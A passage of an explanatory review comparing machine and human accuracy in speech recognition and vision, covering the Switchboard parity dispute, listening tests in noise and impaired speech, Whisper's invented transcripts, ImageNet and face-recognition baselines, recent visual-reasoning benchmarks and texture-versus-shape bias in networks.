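| AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50 (2015) | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet (2012) to ViT-e (2022) | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) to ViT-e (2022) | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

Better algorithms mattered most in the early years, when everyone trained on the same photographs, and computing power and data mattered more later. The algorithms mainly reduced the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy. That requirement halved about every nine months, though the plausible range is four to 25 months.

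The exact percentages are not very reliable. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the halving time ranged from 7.7 months for an accuracy target of 60% to less than one month for a target of 88%. An early design might never reach a high target, however long it trained. If a transformer beats a convolutional network only on a large computer, the choice to credit the idea or the computer is arbitrary.

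The speech experiments suggest a similar sequence. On Switchboard, deep networks cut the error rate from 23.6% to 16.1% with the same 309 hours of training speech. Whisper's later advance came mostly from data, since its design was standard. Computing power was necessary throughout. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) called the history of neural networks inseparable from that of hardware, going back to the perceptron, an early network whose weights were electrical dials turned by motors.

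### The systems of late 2026

Transformers and related networks now dominate both fields, usually trained first on broad data and then on more specific tasks. In speech, Whisper and its smaller variants remain in use. De Oliveira and colleagues also describe a newer recogniser, Parakeet, with 600 million weights. Its developers first trained it on audio without transcripts, by hiding parts of the audio and having the network identify what was missing. They then trained it to transcribe, using about 120,000 hours of English speech. Pretraining without labels, which had proved unnecessary on Switchboard, is back in use on a much larger scale.

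The leading vision systems are general vision-language models, and companies publish only part of how they train them. In the published recipes, developers usually train an image network and a language model separately, then train them together on captioned pictures, documents and web pages. Next they train the combined model on questions paired with good answers. They often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training procedure favours the correct ones.

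Cutting images into patches still causes characteristic errors. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, November 2026) tested Qwen 3.8, a current Chinese model, on strips showing 6 to 20 objects in a row, with ten tokens across each strip. The model counted correctly at least 93% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27% of the time when there were ten of each, and never when there were more objects than tokens. A simple classifier trained on the same image tokens got every count right, so the tokens contained the number but the language model failed to extract it.

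One remedy is to let the model enlarge parts of the picture before it answers. *ResVision* reports results for four current models, Qwen 3.8, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1, on 29 benchmarks. The models averaged about 72% when they answered directly and 74% when they could zoom in. The average rose to 76%, still without retraining, when the program also chose a suitable size for each image and showed the whole picture next to every enlargement.

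## Has machine hearing reached the human level?

By late 2026, the best speech recognisers had transcribed English sentences more accurately than ordinary listeners, in quiet and in background noise. People still did better than machines when researchers last tested damaged radio speech, and one practised listener understood a severely impaired voice better than a machine did. Machines still get many words wrong in crowded rooms and in dialects with few recordings, but few studies have tested people on the same speech.

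### The Switchboard claim

Error rates on Switchboard fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached 5.9%, the same as professional transcribers. "We've reached human parity," said Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's Speech Recognition Tech Achieves Human Parity* reported that on calls between friends and family, which are harder, the machine got 11.1% of the words wrong and the transcribers 11.3%. A few months later, Microsoft's researchers revised the machine's figures to 5.8% and 11.0%.

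The often-quoted human error rate of 4% came from a personal communication that nobody could trace. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) therefore measured a new one in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, to see how professional transcribers perform on a normal working day. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings a week to an outside company, where one person typed a transcript and a second corrected it. The researchers added the test calls to one week's recordings without telling the transcribers.

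The people and the machine both received the calls as short clips with only one side of the conversation. This made the voices easier to separate, but the transcribers couldn't hear what the speaker was replying to.

The machine's lead of 0.1 percentage points on Switchboard amounts to about 20 words out of 21,400 and was not statistically significant. The machine combined the outputs of several recognisers. On their own, these got between 6.4% and 7.7% of the words wrong, so none matched the transcribers.

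### IBM's more careful transcribers

IBM doubted the human figure and paid another company, Appen, to transcribe the same calls more carefully (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). Appen chose three transcribers for their past work and taught them the conventions of the official transcripts, such as how to write half-finished words. The transcribers listened to everything three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech. A senior colleague then checked their work.

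| Transcript | Switchboard | Friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's machine, revised figures | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's machine, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues compared their machine with the best of the three transcribers, who got 5.1% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 6.8% on calls between friends and family. They concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but a "distant dream" on the family calls. Picking the best transcriber after seeing the scores favours people slightly, but even the worst of the three made far fewer errors than either machine on those calls.

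Most of the difference between the two human figures for family calls seems to come from short words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best transcriber. Someone typing up a call for ordinary use may well skip a stuttered "I", but the official scoring counts this as an error. IBM's transcribers could also hear the whole conversation, which is another likely reason for the difference (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*).

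The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes these recordings, had earlier found that care made an even larger difference on similar calls. Very careful transcripts of the same call differed in 4.1% to 4.5% of the words, and quick ones in 9.6%. A machine with a 6% error rate would be better than a quick transcriber and worse than a careful one. Stolcke and Droppo, who worked at Microsoft, accepted that IBM had come closer to the limit of human accuracy. But they pointed out that people could do better if more of them worked on each call and discussed their disagreements, so any human baseline depends on how much effort goes into the transcripts.

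In August 2017, Microsoft announced that its recogniser had also reached a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, partly by using the whole conversation so far to predict the next word. The announcement gave no figure for calls between friends and family. It listed distant microphones in noisy rooms, accents, and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers in the test appeared in the training recordings, so the machines, including their own, might have learned the speakers' voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by looking at the other four. Microsoft's machine got 7.5% of their words wrong, compared with 5.9% for the familiar speakers. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%. The four speakers were probably harder to understand,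 though four is a small sample.

### Were the mistakes alike?

People and the machine mostly had trouble with the same speakers. Stolcke and Droppo found that the human and machine error rates had a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on the family calls. Both also tended to confuse or drop the same short words, such as "a", "the", "was" and "is".

The main exception was that the machine more often mistook hesitations such as "uh" for acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". On the family calls, it did so 45 times and the transcribers did so five times. The two sound similar, but speakers use "uh" to get the other person to wait and "uh-huh" to encourage them to go on. People rarely confuse them, perhaps because they follow whose turn it is to speak, whereas the machine had no model of turn-taking.

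At a conference in New Orleans, the researchers turned the comparison into a game. Players, most of whom knew something about speech processing, saw the correct text of an utterance with the human and machine transcripts side by side, and had to say which transcript a person had made. They could not hear the call. They were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

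These results suggest that the machine made the kinds of errors that people make. Stolcke and Droppo didn't report how often people and the machine got the same individual word wrong, which would be the closest equivalent to the error consistency that vision researchers measure.

### Correcting the answer key

At error rates this low, mistakes in the official transcripts begin to matter. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist check the transcripts against the recordings. The official software had expanded every contraction, so that "I'm" became "I am" whatever the speaker had said, and most of the corrections undid this. These corrections and fairer scoring rules halved the error rate of a newer IBM recogniser, from 4.6% to 2.3%.

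Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts from commercial services staffed by people. The best two got 4.3% and 4.8% of the words wrong. Two others got 11.7% and 13.0% wrong, but their transcripts didn't label the speakers, which made them harder to score fairly. The linguist could consult the human transcripts but not the machine ones, so any bias in the corrections should have favored the people.

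IBM's recogniser had the advantages of receiving the calls already cut into utterances and being tuned on the test itself. Microsoft's commercial recogniser had to process whole five-minute recordings and got 4.5% of words wrong, which placed it between the two best human services. It cost about 3 cents a minute, compared with $1.25 and $2.75 for the human services. By 2022, machines had therefore reached the level of good commercial transcribers on Switchboard, and one research system had probably passed it.

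### Listeners and machines in 2026

The most direct recent comparison in noise is the University of Hamburg listening test by de Oliveira and colleagues, published in May 2026. Twenty people transcribed recordings of actors' sentences, which averaged 11 seconds and could be paused and replayed. In the noisy versions, the speech had between about half and ten times the power of the noise. The table shows word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

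| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |

In noise, people made almost three times as many errors as Parakeet. QuartzNet and wav2vec2, older recognisers that learned from much less varied audio, were about as good as people on clean speech, but in noise they made two to three times as many errors as people did. Researchers could therefore infer very little about how a recogniser would perform in noise from its parity with people on clean speech.

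The test used only 30 different recordings, and each person transcribed three noisy ones. The paper says that the listeners came from diverse backgrounds but doesn't report how many were native speakers, which can greatly affect the results. The sentences were also only loosely connected, so listeners had little context. Still, Patman and Chodroff got a similar result with native British listeners.

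Noise-removal software made both people and the best machines less accurate at recognizing speech. Even with the best of five such programs, listeners got 81.2% of the words right, down from 85.6%, and Parakeet got 89.8%, down from 95.0%. The programs leave distortions that neither people nor machines are used to.

People did better than a machine at transcribing American religious radio. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) describes 172,000 hours of broadcasts that the Pew Research Center transcribed with Whisper large-v3 turbo. To check the quality, people transcribed about 600 clips, and Whisper's transcripts differed from theirs by 5.14%. A second person independently transcribed 100 of the clips, and the two human transcripts differed by 2.57%.

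The true gap may be larger, because the difference between two human transcripts includes both people's mistakes. If each person independently got about 1.3% of the words wrong, their transcripts would differ by about 2.6%. Whisper's 5.14% would then include 1.3% from the person and about 3.9% from the machine, three times the human rate.

On the other hand, two people may share habits that Whisper lacks, such as leaving out a false start, and the scoring would count that against the machine. Conversation has no correct transcript except one a person has made, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out. The Hamburg test avoided this problem because the actors read from a script. The 100 clips may also have been easier than the rest. Whisper's error rate ranged from 3.9% on sermons to 7.6% on programmes with callers.

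Whisper is also no longer among the most accurate recognisers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured an error rate of 4.2% for Whisper large-v3 on its speech benchmark, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led at the time with 2.3%. StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese company StepFun, reached 1.7% in September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). If the same improvement carried over to religious radio, StepAudio would make about as many errors as the second transcriber, but nobody seems to have tested this.

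The Artificial Analysis benchmark and the Open ASR Leaderboard have no human scores, and their error rates depend heavily on the recordings. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, released in October 2026, got 2.81% of the words wrong on Artificial Analysis and an average of 5.33% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, according to InfoCity's *Nvidia представила открытую ИИ-модель Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe для распознавания речи* (2026).

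The rankings also weight every word equally. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested recognisers on 300 workplace recordings full of phone numbers, file names and similar details. Whisper large-v3 and a newer version of Parakeet both got about 10% of the words wrong, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87% of these details and Parakeet's 79%.

### Damaged, impaired and unfamiliar speech

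Police officers and firefighters use digital radios that compress speech into very few bits. When interference corrupts a run of bits, the voice becomes garbled or drops out, a different problem from background noise. Janak, Dozier and colleagues simulated these faults in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025). A synthetic voice read out car number plates in the radio alphabet, with "Alpha" for A and "Bravo" for B. Twenty-nine people recruited online heard 60 recordings each, once only, and typed in the plates.

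The listeners did better than Google's recogniser in every condition and better than Whisper in most. The largest version of Whisper was about level with them when the recordings were least damaged, but the gap widened as the runs of corrupted bits got longer. The listeners had the advantage of knowing that every recording contained a number plate. The researchers partly made up for this with a program that replaced each word in the machine's transcript with the most similar word from the radio alphabet. The recognisers date from about 2023, so newer ones might do better.

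Changes in speed also affect machines and people differently. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) compared listeners with a recogniser based on wav2vec2 on English sentences played at between a quarter and twice normal speed. Both got worse in almost exactly the same pattern as playback got faster, but people lost far less accuracy than the machine as it got slower. The machine was tested on only 15 sentences.

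The hardest speech in any of these comparisons came from a Czech teenager with a spinal injury, who breathes through an opening in the windpipe and has little control over the muscles used for speech. Whisper large-v3 didn't recognise a single word. Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues built a recogniser for this one voice (*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, 2026). They took a small version of Whisper and trained it further, first on ordinary Czech, then on Czech recordings altered to resemble the teenager's speech, and finally on about 27 hours of the teenager's own speech. To alter the recordings, they replaced the tone of the voice with a hiss, slowed the speech down fourfold and added pauses.

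To compare it with people, they played 25 phrases of one to three words to eight strangers and four of the teenager's assistants. The score is the character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts letters.

| Listener | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Strangers, average | 118% |
| Assistants, average | 71% |
| Personal recogniser | 57% |
| Best assistant | 42% |

The best assistant was one of the researchers, who had worked with the recordings for a long time and knew what the teenager was likely to say. The other assistants normally watch the teenager's lips and ask when they are unsure, so a sound-only test probably understates how well they understand the teenager in daily life. The machine had still learned to recognize the teenager's speech much better than a stranger could, and the teenager considers it useful.

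For most dialects and smaller languages, the main difficulty is a lack of transcribed recordings. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) found that machines' error rate on Arabic was still about 3.5 percentage points higher than people's on average. Recognisers have improved since, but not equally for every dialect. Libnanews' *Arabic Voice Recognition* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which a recogniser trained on several Arabic dialects got 30.0% of the words wrong in Lebanese speech. Training on another 25 hours of Lebanese recordings lowered this only to 28.1%. The article gives no human score, and some of these errors may be spelling differences, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling.

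### Several people talking at once

In 2006, ten years before Microsoft's claim, a machine first beat people at following one of two overlapping voices. Researchers had organised a contest using recordings of two people speaking short commands at the same time, such as "place white at L 3 now". The task was to report the letter and number spoken by whoever said "white". IBM's system got 21.6% of these wrong, and human listeners got 22.3% wrong.

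The system looked for the pair of commands that, spoken together, would best explain the mixed sound. It could do this because every command in the contest had six words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of about 50 words, and the system had trained on recordings of all 34 possible speakers. A real conversation has none of these limits. Even Microsoft's 2016 recogniser assumed that each end of a telephone call had only one speaker. When a second person joined in at one end, it got 37.5% of that person's words wrong in one call and 64.7% in another.

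Newer systems handle overlapping speech much better. According to InfoCity, Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe can process an hour-long recording of up to eight people. On a test with simultaneous speech, it came first of 14 systems, missing 8.3% of the words, compared with a median of about 31% for the others. These figures don't include words transcribed wrongly, and the test has no human score.

Everyday recordings are often worse because the microphone is far from the speaker. Researchers who study how children learn to talk sometimes have them wear a small recorder all day. In *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments*, Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen (2025) ran Whisper on 193 minutes of adult speech from such recordings, and it got 51% of the words wrong on average. Some of the speech in such recordings is clear, but some is completely unintelligible.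 Kocharov and colleagues trained a program to predict which transcripts were reliable. For the 30% of the speech it selected, the average error rate was 16%, and more than half of the utterances had no errors.

Recordings from police body cameras pose similar problems. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a word error rate of 32.4% for a system based on Whisper, though the test had only 484 words. Neither study had a second person transcribe the recordings independently. People produced the correct transcripts, so they can evidently understand much of this speech, but how much better they do than the systems is unknown.

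People in a noisy room can also ask a speaker to repeat something, which no test on recordings allows. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) gives a recogniser the same option. When its confidence in a few words is low, it quotes the words on either side, asks what the speaker said in between, and then changes only that part of the transcript. The researchers tested this on recordings of meetings and dinner parties.

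### Words that nobody said

Some recognisers produce fluent text when there is no speech. Whisper, for example, may transcribe ten seconds of silence or a humming fridge as a complete sentence, where a person would write nothing. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the Whisper transcripts they examined.

This happens because Whisper's predictions depend partly on the text it has already produced. When the audio contains no recognisable words, Whisper relies mostly on that text and outputs a plausible continuation. This can also cause loops, because once a phrase has appeared twice, the model rates a third appearance as likely.

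With this design, Whisper left out the fewest words of any recogniser in the Hamburg test, but it also added the most when the noise was loud.

People do sometimes write words that nobody said. The strangers who listened to the Czech teenager had an average error rate above 100%, which is possible only if they added text. But they had to write something, and they knew that someone was speaking.

Developers can reduce the problem by giving the recogniser only speech. The Pew researchers used a program to divide each broadcast into speech and music, then passed only the speech to Whisper. Nadrchal and colleagues trained a separate detector for the teenager's faint voice, and also discarded any transcript to which the recogniser assigned a low probability.

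### Sounds and music

Machines have passed people at naming isolated everyday sounds. In 2015 Karol Piczak published ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 categories, including dogs, rain, church bells and chainsaws. People recruited online got 81% right. They almost always recognised a crying baby but often missed a washing machine. By 2022 the best neural networks got about 98% right, but unlike the people, they had trained on labelled recordings from the same collection.

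Answering questions about a recording is harder than naming the sounds in it. MMAU, a benchmark from October 2024, has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on speech, everyday sounds and music. A question might ask which instrument enters last, or what probably caused a series of noises. People got about 82% right, while the best model in the original study, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 53%. By late 2025 the best published scores were between 75% and 80%.

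MMAU-Pro, a harder successor from 2025, includes recordings several minutes long and questions that require comparing clips. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a leading model at the time, got 59% right.

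## Has machine vision reached the human level?

By late 2026, machines named the objects in ordinary photographs at least as accurately as people, and the best face recognition systems were more accurate than most specialists. Adults were still far better than machines at counting, following a line through a tangle and working out what was happening in a scene.

### One person's 5.1%

In February 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported a network with a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet. The title of their paper said that the network surpassed human-level performance, which they took to be an error of 5.1%.

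The 5.1% was the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, who had written the pessimistic blog post of 2012. The contest's organisers, Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, had built a program that displayed a photograph next to all 1,000 categories, with example pictures of each. Karpathy practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 and got 76 wrong. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got 102 of the same photographs wrong, or 6.8%.

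A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs and got 31 out of 258 wrong, or 12.0%. GoogLeNet got 15 of the same 258 wrong. In 2014 it was somewhat worse than the first annotator and made about half as many errors as the second.

Lack of practice probably explains most of the difference between the two, because the test demands a lot of knowledge. In 28 of his 76 errors, Karpathy confused similar categories, such as two breeds of dog. In another 18, he hadn't realised that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet seldom made such mistakes, but it missed small or thin objects and could misclassify photographs with colour filters.

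The single label on each photograph was a problem too. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues at Google collected new labels for ImageNet's validation photographs, allowing several per picture. The best networks' predictions matched the new labels slightly more often than the original labels did, so by then a higher score on the original labels was a poor sign of better recognition.

In the same year, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues listed every acceptable label for about 40,000 photographs and then gave five trained people the full 1,000-category test. Only the newest networks, from 2020, matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than animals or plants, people were about four percentage points more accurate than the best network. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way, their lead was about ten points. The people did equally well on both sets,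 while every network did worse on the new one.

By this stricter measure, the networks of 2015 had not reached the level of a well-trained person, but newer ones probably have. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, published in January 2026, criticises earlier parity claims for relying on top-5 scores and ignoring basic differences between human and machine vision. In its own experiments, recent networks still matched or exceeded human accuracy.

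### Faces

Face recognition has a better human baseline than ImageNet, because courts and police forces employ people to compare faces. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 184 people, including forensic examiners and "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural talent for faces. The professionals could take up to three months and use their normal tools. Each participant rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person.

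The score below is the chance that a random pair of images showing the same person gets a higher rating than a random pair showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The human scores are medians.

| Who compared the faces | Score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
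| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

In two years, algorithms went from the level of a student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. The test used only twenty pairs, and individuals varied so much that some students beat some examiners. Still, averaging the ratings of one examiner and the best algorithm worked better than averaging those of two examiners.

No person could attempt to search a large database of faces. In 2002 the best system ranked the right person first in 73% of searches among 37,437 people. When NIST ran similar tests in 2018 with photographs of 12 million people, the best system failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. By 2025 the best systems failed in roughly 0.1% of searches.

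Those searches used reasonably good portraits, and the averages don't show the differences between groups. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The algorithms with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate overall.

### Clocks, tangled lines and eggs

General vision-language models can describe a photograph in detail but still fail at things most adults do easily. On a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model, GPT-5.4, was right 50.6% of the time and people about 90%, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). When psychologists at the University of Auckland gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical vision tests, the systems were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines, according to the university's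 *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026).

Three larger tests from 2026 measure this weakness.

| Test | Questions | Best model | Its score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision (January) | 388 | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense (October) | 522 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 93.1% |
| HumanSightBench (November) | 2,876 | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% in three tries | No separate score |

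For the earliest of these, Chen, Xie and colleagues (*BabyVision*, 2026) started from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They picked about 100 typical pictures, searched the internet for similar ones, and discarded any that needed much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts then had to agree on each answer. Some questions ask which shadow belongs to an object, and others ask where a line in a tangle ends.

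On the tangled lines, adults got 89.5% right, GPT-5.2 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 13.2%. Adults scored 80% at finding two identical figures among many similar ones, and Gemini scored 14.7%. Gemini came much closer at counting clusters of shapes, with 66.7% against the adults' 88.9%. In a pilot study with children aged 3 to 12, Gemini was about 20% behind the six-year-olds.

These models score far higher on material that looks harder. Gemini 3 Pro got 92.8% on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with pictures. But Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier model scored 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures, so a good score is weak evidence of visual ability.

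*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of everyday visual tasks, including reading blurred labels, comparing colours and working out how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the questions about fine differences between things, 58.0% of those about text in images, and 27.5% of the counting questions. No other model in the study did better at counting.

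Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested whether models can infer things that a picture implies but doesn't show. Annotators wrote questions about 288 images and 234 video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. They rejected questions that a close-up of the picture would answer. Models did worst on questions about people's intentions and relationships, averaging 24.4%, compared with 34.1% on the rest.

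Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by one of the two companies behind the test, gives some of the questions that the leading models got wrong. Shown a striped flag, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said three times that the wind was blowing from right to left, when it was blowing towards the camera. Asked whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf, all three wrongly said there was too little space.

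Some of the marking looks harsh. One question is about which side of the frame a traveller in a painting entered from. The right answer is the bottom edge, and the models got no credit for "the lower-left side". Another requires the viewer to infer from some open access panels that the people around an aircraft are crew, not visitors. That seems more a likely guess than something the photograph proves.

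### How to read the scores

People who build vision tests choose the questions and often leave out those that models already answer correctly, so a score of 53.6% does not mean that a machine has about half of a person's visual ability.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions that people find easy, and a model gets 900 of them right. If the team removes 800 of those 900 because they no longer separate good models from bad ones, the model gets 100 of the remaining 200 right, and its score falls from 90% to 50% even though its vision hasn't changed. Su and colleagues removed questions in this way, and they describe PerceptionBench, another recent test, as derived from models' failures on earlier benchmarks. BabyVision's questions came from children's books and tests, so its low scores are harder to explain by selection, although its makers may well have chosen kinds of task they knew models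 were bad at.

The way questions were selected also raises the human scores. HumanSightBench included a question only if three people independently answered it correctly, and Humanity's Sixth Sense kept only the 522 of its 3,466 questions whose answers every reviewer accepted. The 93.1% is therefore human accuracy on questions whose answers people had already agreed on. It comes from twenty new annotators, who scored 85.7% even on the 63 questions where they said they were unsure.

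HumanSightBench also scores the models leniently, counting a question as solved if any of three attempts is right. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% this way. Its score on a single attempt could be from 21.9%, if it answered each solved question correctly only once, to 65.6%, if it was right all three times. The single-attempt score matters more to anyone who relies on the model for one answer.

Even so, the gap is real. Ordinary adults find all these questions easy, and the models needed the pictures to answer them. When Guo and colleagues removed the images and clips, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%.

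The gap is also closing quickly on some tests. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the older GPT-5.6 Sol got 30.0% and GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. On HumanSightBench's counting questions, the same two models got 10.7% and 27.5%. All of these tests are too new to show whether models will keep improving until they reach the human score.

### Where the picture gets lost

More thinking doesn't solve the problem. The 25 models tested on Humanity's Sixth Sense averaged about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per question, on questions that people answer at a glance. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53%, the model misjudged something visible, such as the size of a gap or the direction a person was facing. In 41%, it failed to infer something hidden, such as what lay behind an obstacle. Only 5% came from faulty logic applied to correct facts. When at least five models got the same question wrong,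 typically 80% of their errors had the same cause.

*ResVision* traced some of these failures inside a model. In the counting experiment described earlier, information about the number of objects was still present after the image network but was lost in the language model.

Fine detail can also be lost before it reaches the language model, which then can't recover it by reasoning. In one test, Qwen 3.8 was given patterns of thin stripes and then the same patterns with light and dark swapped. When more than about two pairs of stripes fell within a single token, the final tokens for a pattern and its reverse were almost the same, even though the two were still clearly different after the first layer of the image network.

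Enlarging part of the picture helps with both problems because it spreads the same detail over more tokens, but the model receives the enlarged piece as a separate image and may be unable to tell where it belongs. In a test on 50 pictures from BabyVision, the model had to locate an enlarged detail in the whole scene. It succeeded 72% of the time at every enlargement tested when it also had the complete picture, and 40% to 58% of the time when it had only the enlarged piece.

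Their remedy first estimates how much fine structure an image contains. A photograph of a clear sky stays small, while a dense diagram gets more pixels and so more tokens. For three of the four models tested, this resizing alone added between 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points to the average score on 29 benchmarks. Adding zooming brought the gain to between 3.4 and 4.9 points, which is small compared with the 40-point gaps on the tests above.

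Models can also learn where to look. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to find buttons and other items on screenshots by cropping and inspecting parts of the image. During training, the models earned extra reward if their crops covered the target. They also improved on PerceptionBench, which has 3,000 questions on ten visual abilities and isn't about screens. One gained about three points and the other seven over their scores after only imitating a stronger model. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the models improved on screenshots but got worse at PerceptionBench.

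The models may do poorly partly because they have to answer in words, whereas a child following a tangled line can trace it with a finger. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked image and video generators to draw the solution onto the picture. The generators followed lines and spotted differences better than expected, but not reliably.

### Cats with elephant skin

A machine that names objects correctly may use different evidence than a person does. The best-known demonstration is a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced such pictures, and people almost always called them cats. Networks trained on ImageNet classified them by texture in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases, depending on the network's design, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023).

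Relying on texture is sensible for ImageNet, where fur and feathers are usually enough to identify an animal, but it fails when the surface is misleading or missing. The difference between people and networks has shrunk since 2018 but not disappeared. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, used flat outlines filled with the texture of another object. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, and five leading networks did so in 35%. Only the people had instructions to judge the shape, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the networks named either the shape or the texture in only 61% of trials.

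In September 2026, Biyu He's group at New York University published the largest comparison of this kind, with more than 200 networks. The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into black silhouettes and removed the outline from others, leaving only a texture, such as fur, or a frame full of small copies of the object. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports that no network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and that the networks did consistently worse than people on silhouettes.

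The group then filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most of the networks labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. Networks trained on images with captions generally behaved more like people, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than people. Several differences between the studies may explain this. Athreya and Malladi included 23 commercial models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, and gave their 15 image networks other examples to learn the categories from. There were only 16 categories to choose from. They also reused human answers from the 2018 texture study, whose participants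 saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise. The models had no such limit, and people would probably have done better without it.

Only four of the 34 models, all commercial and led by Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people about which silhouettes were hard as closely as people agreed with each other. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. In Xu and colleagues' study of distorted photographs, no model had come close to the agreement between two people, so this result suggests that some recent models make human-like errors, at least on silhouettes. The estimates are rough because they are based on 80 pictures.

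The answer also depends on the task. Athreya and Malladi tested how models group colours and judge which of three objects is the odd one out, and a model that resembled people on one task often didn't on another. The way a network learns seems to matter more than its size. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of pictures made from the same patches, arranged to show, say, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network that uses only the individual patches can't tell the two pictures apart. The networks that did best had learned from captions or unlabelled images rather than from ImageNet's categories.

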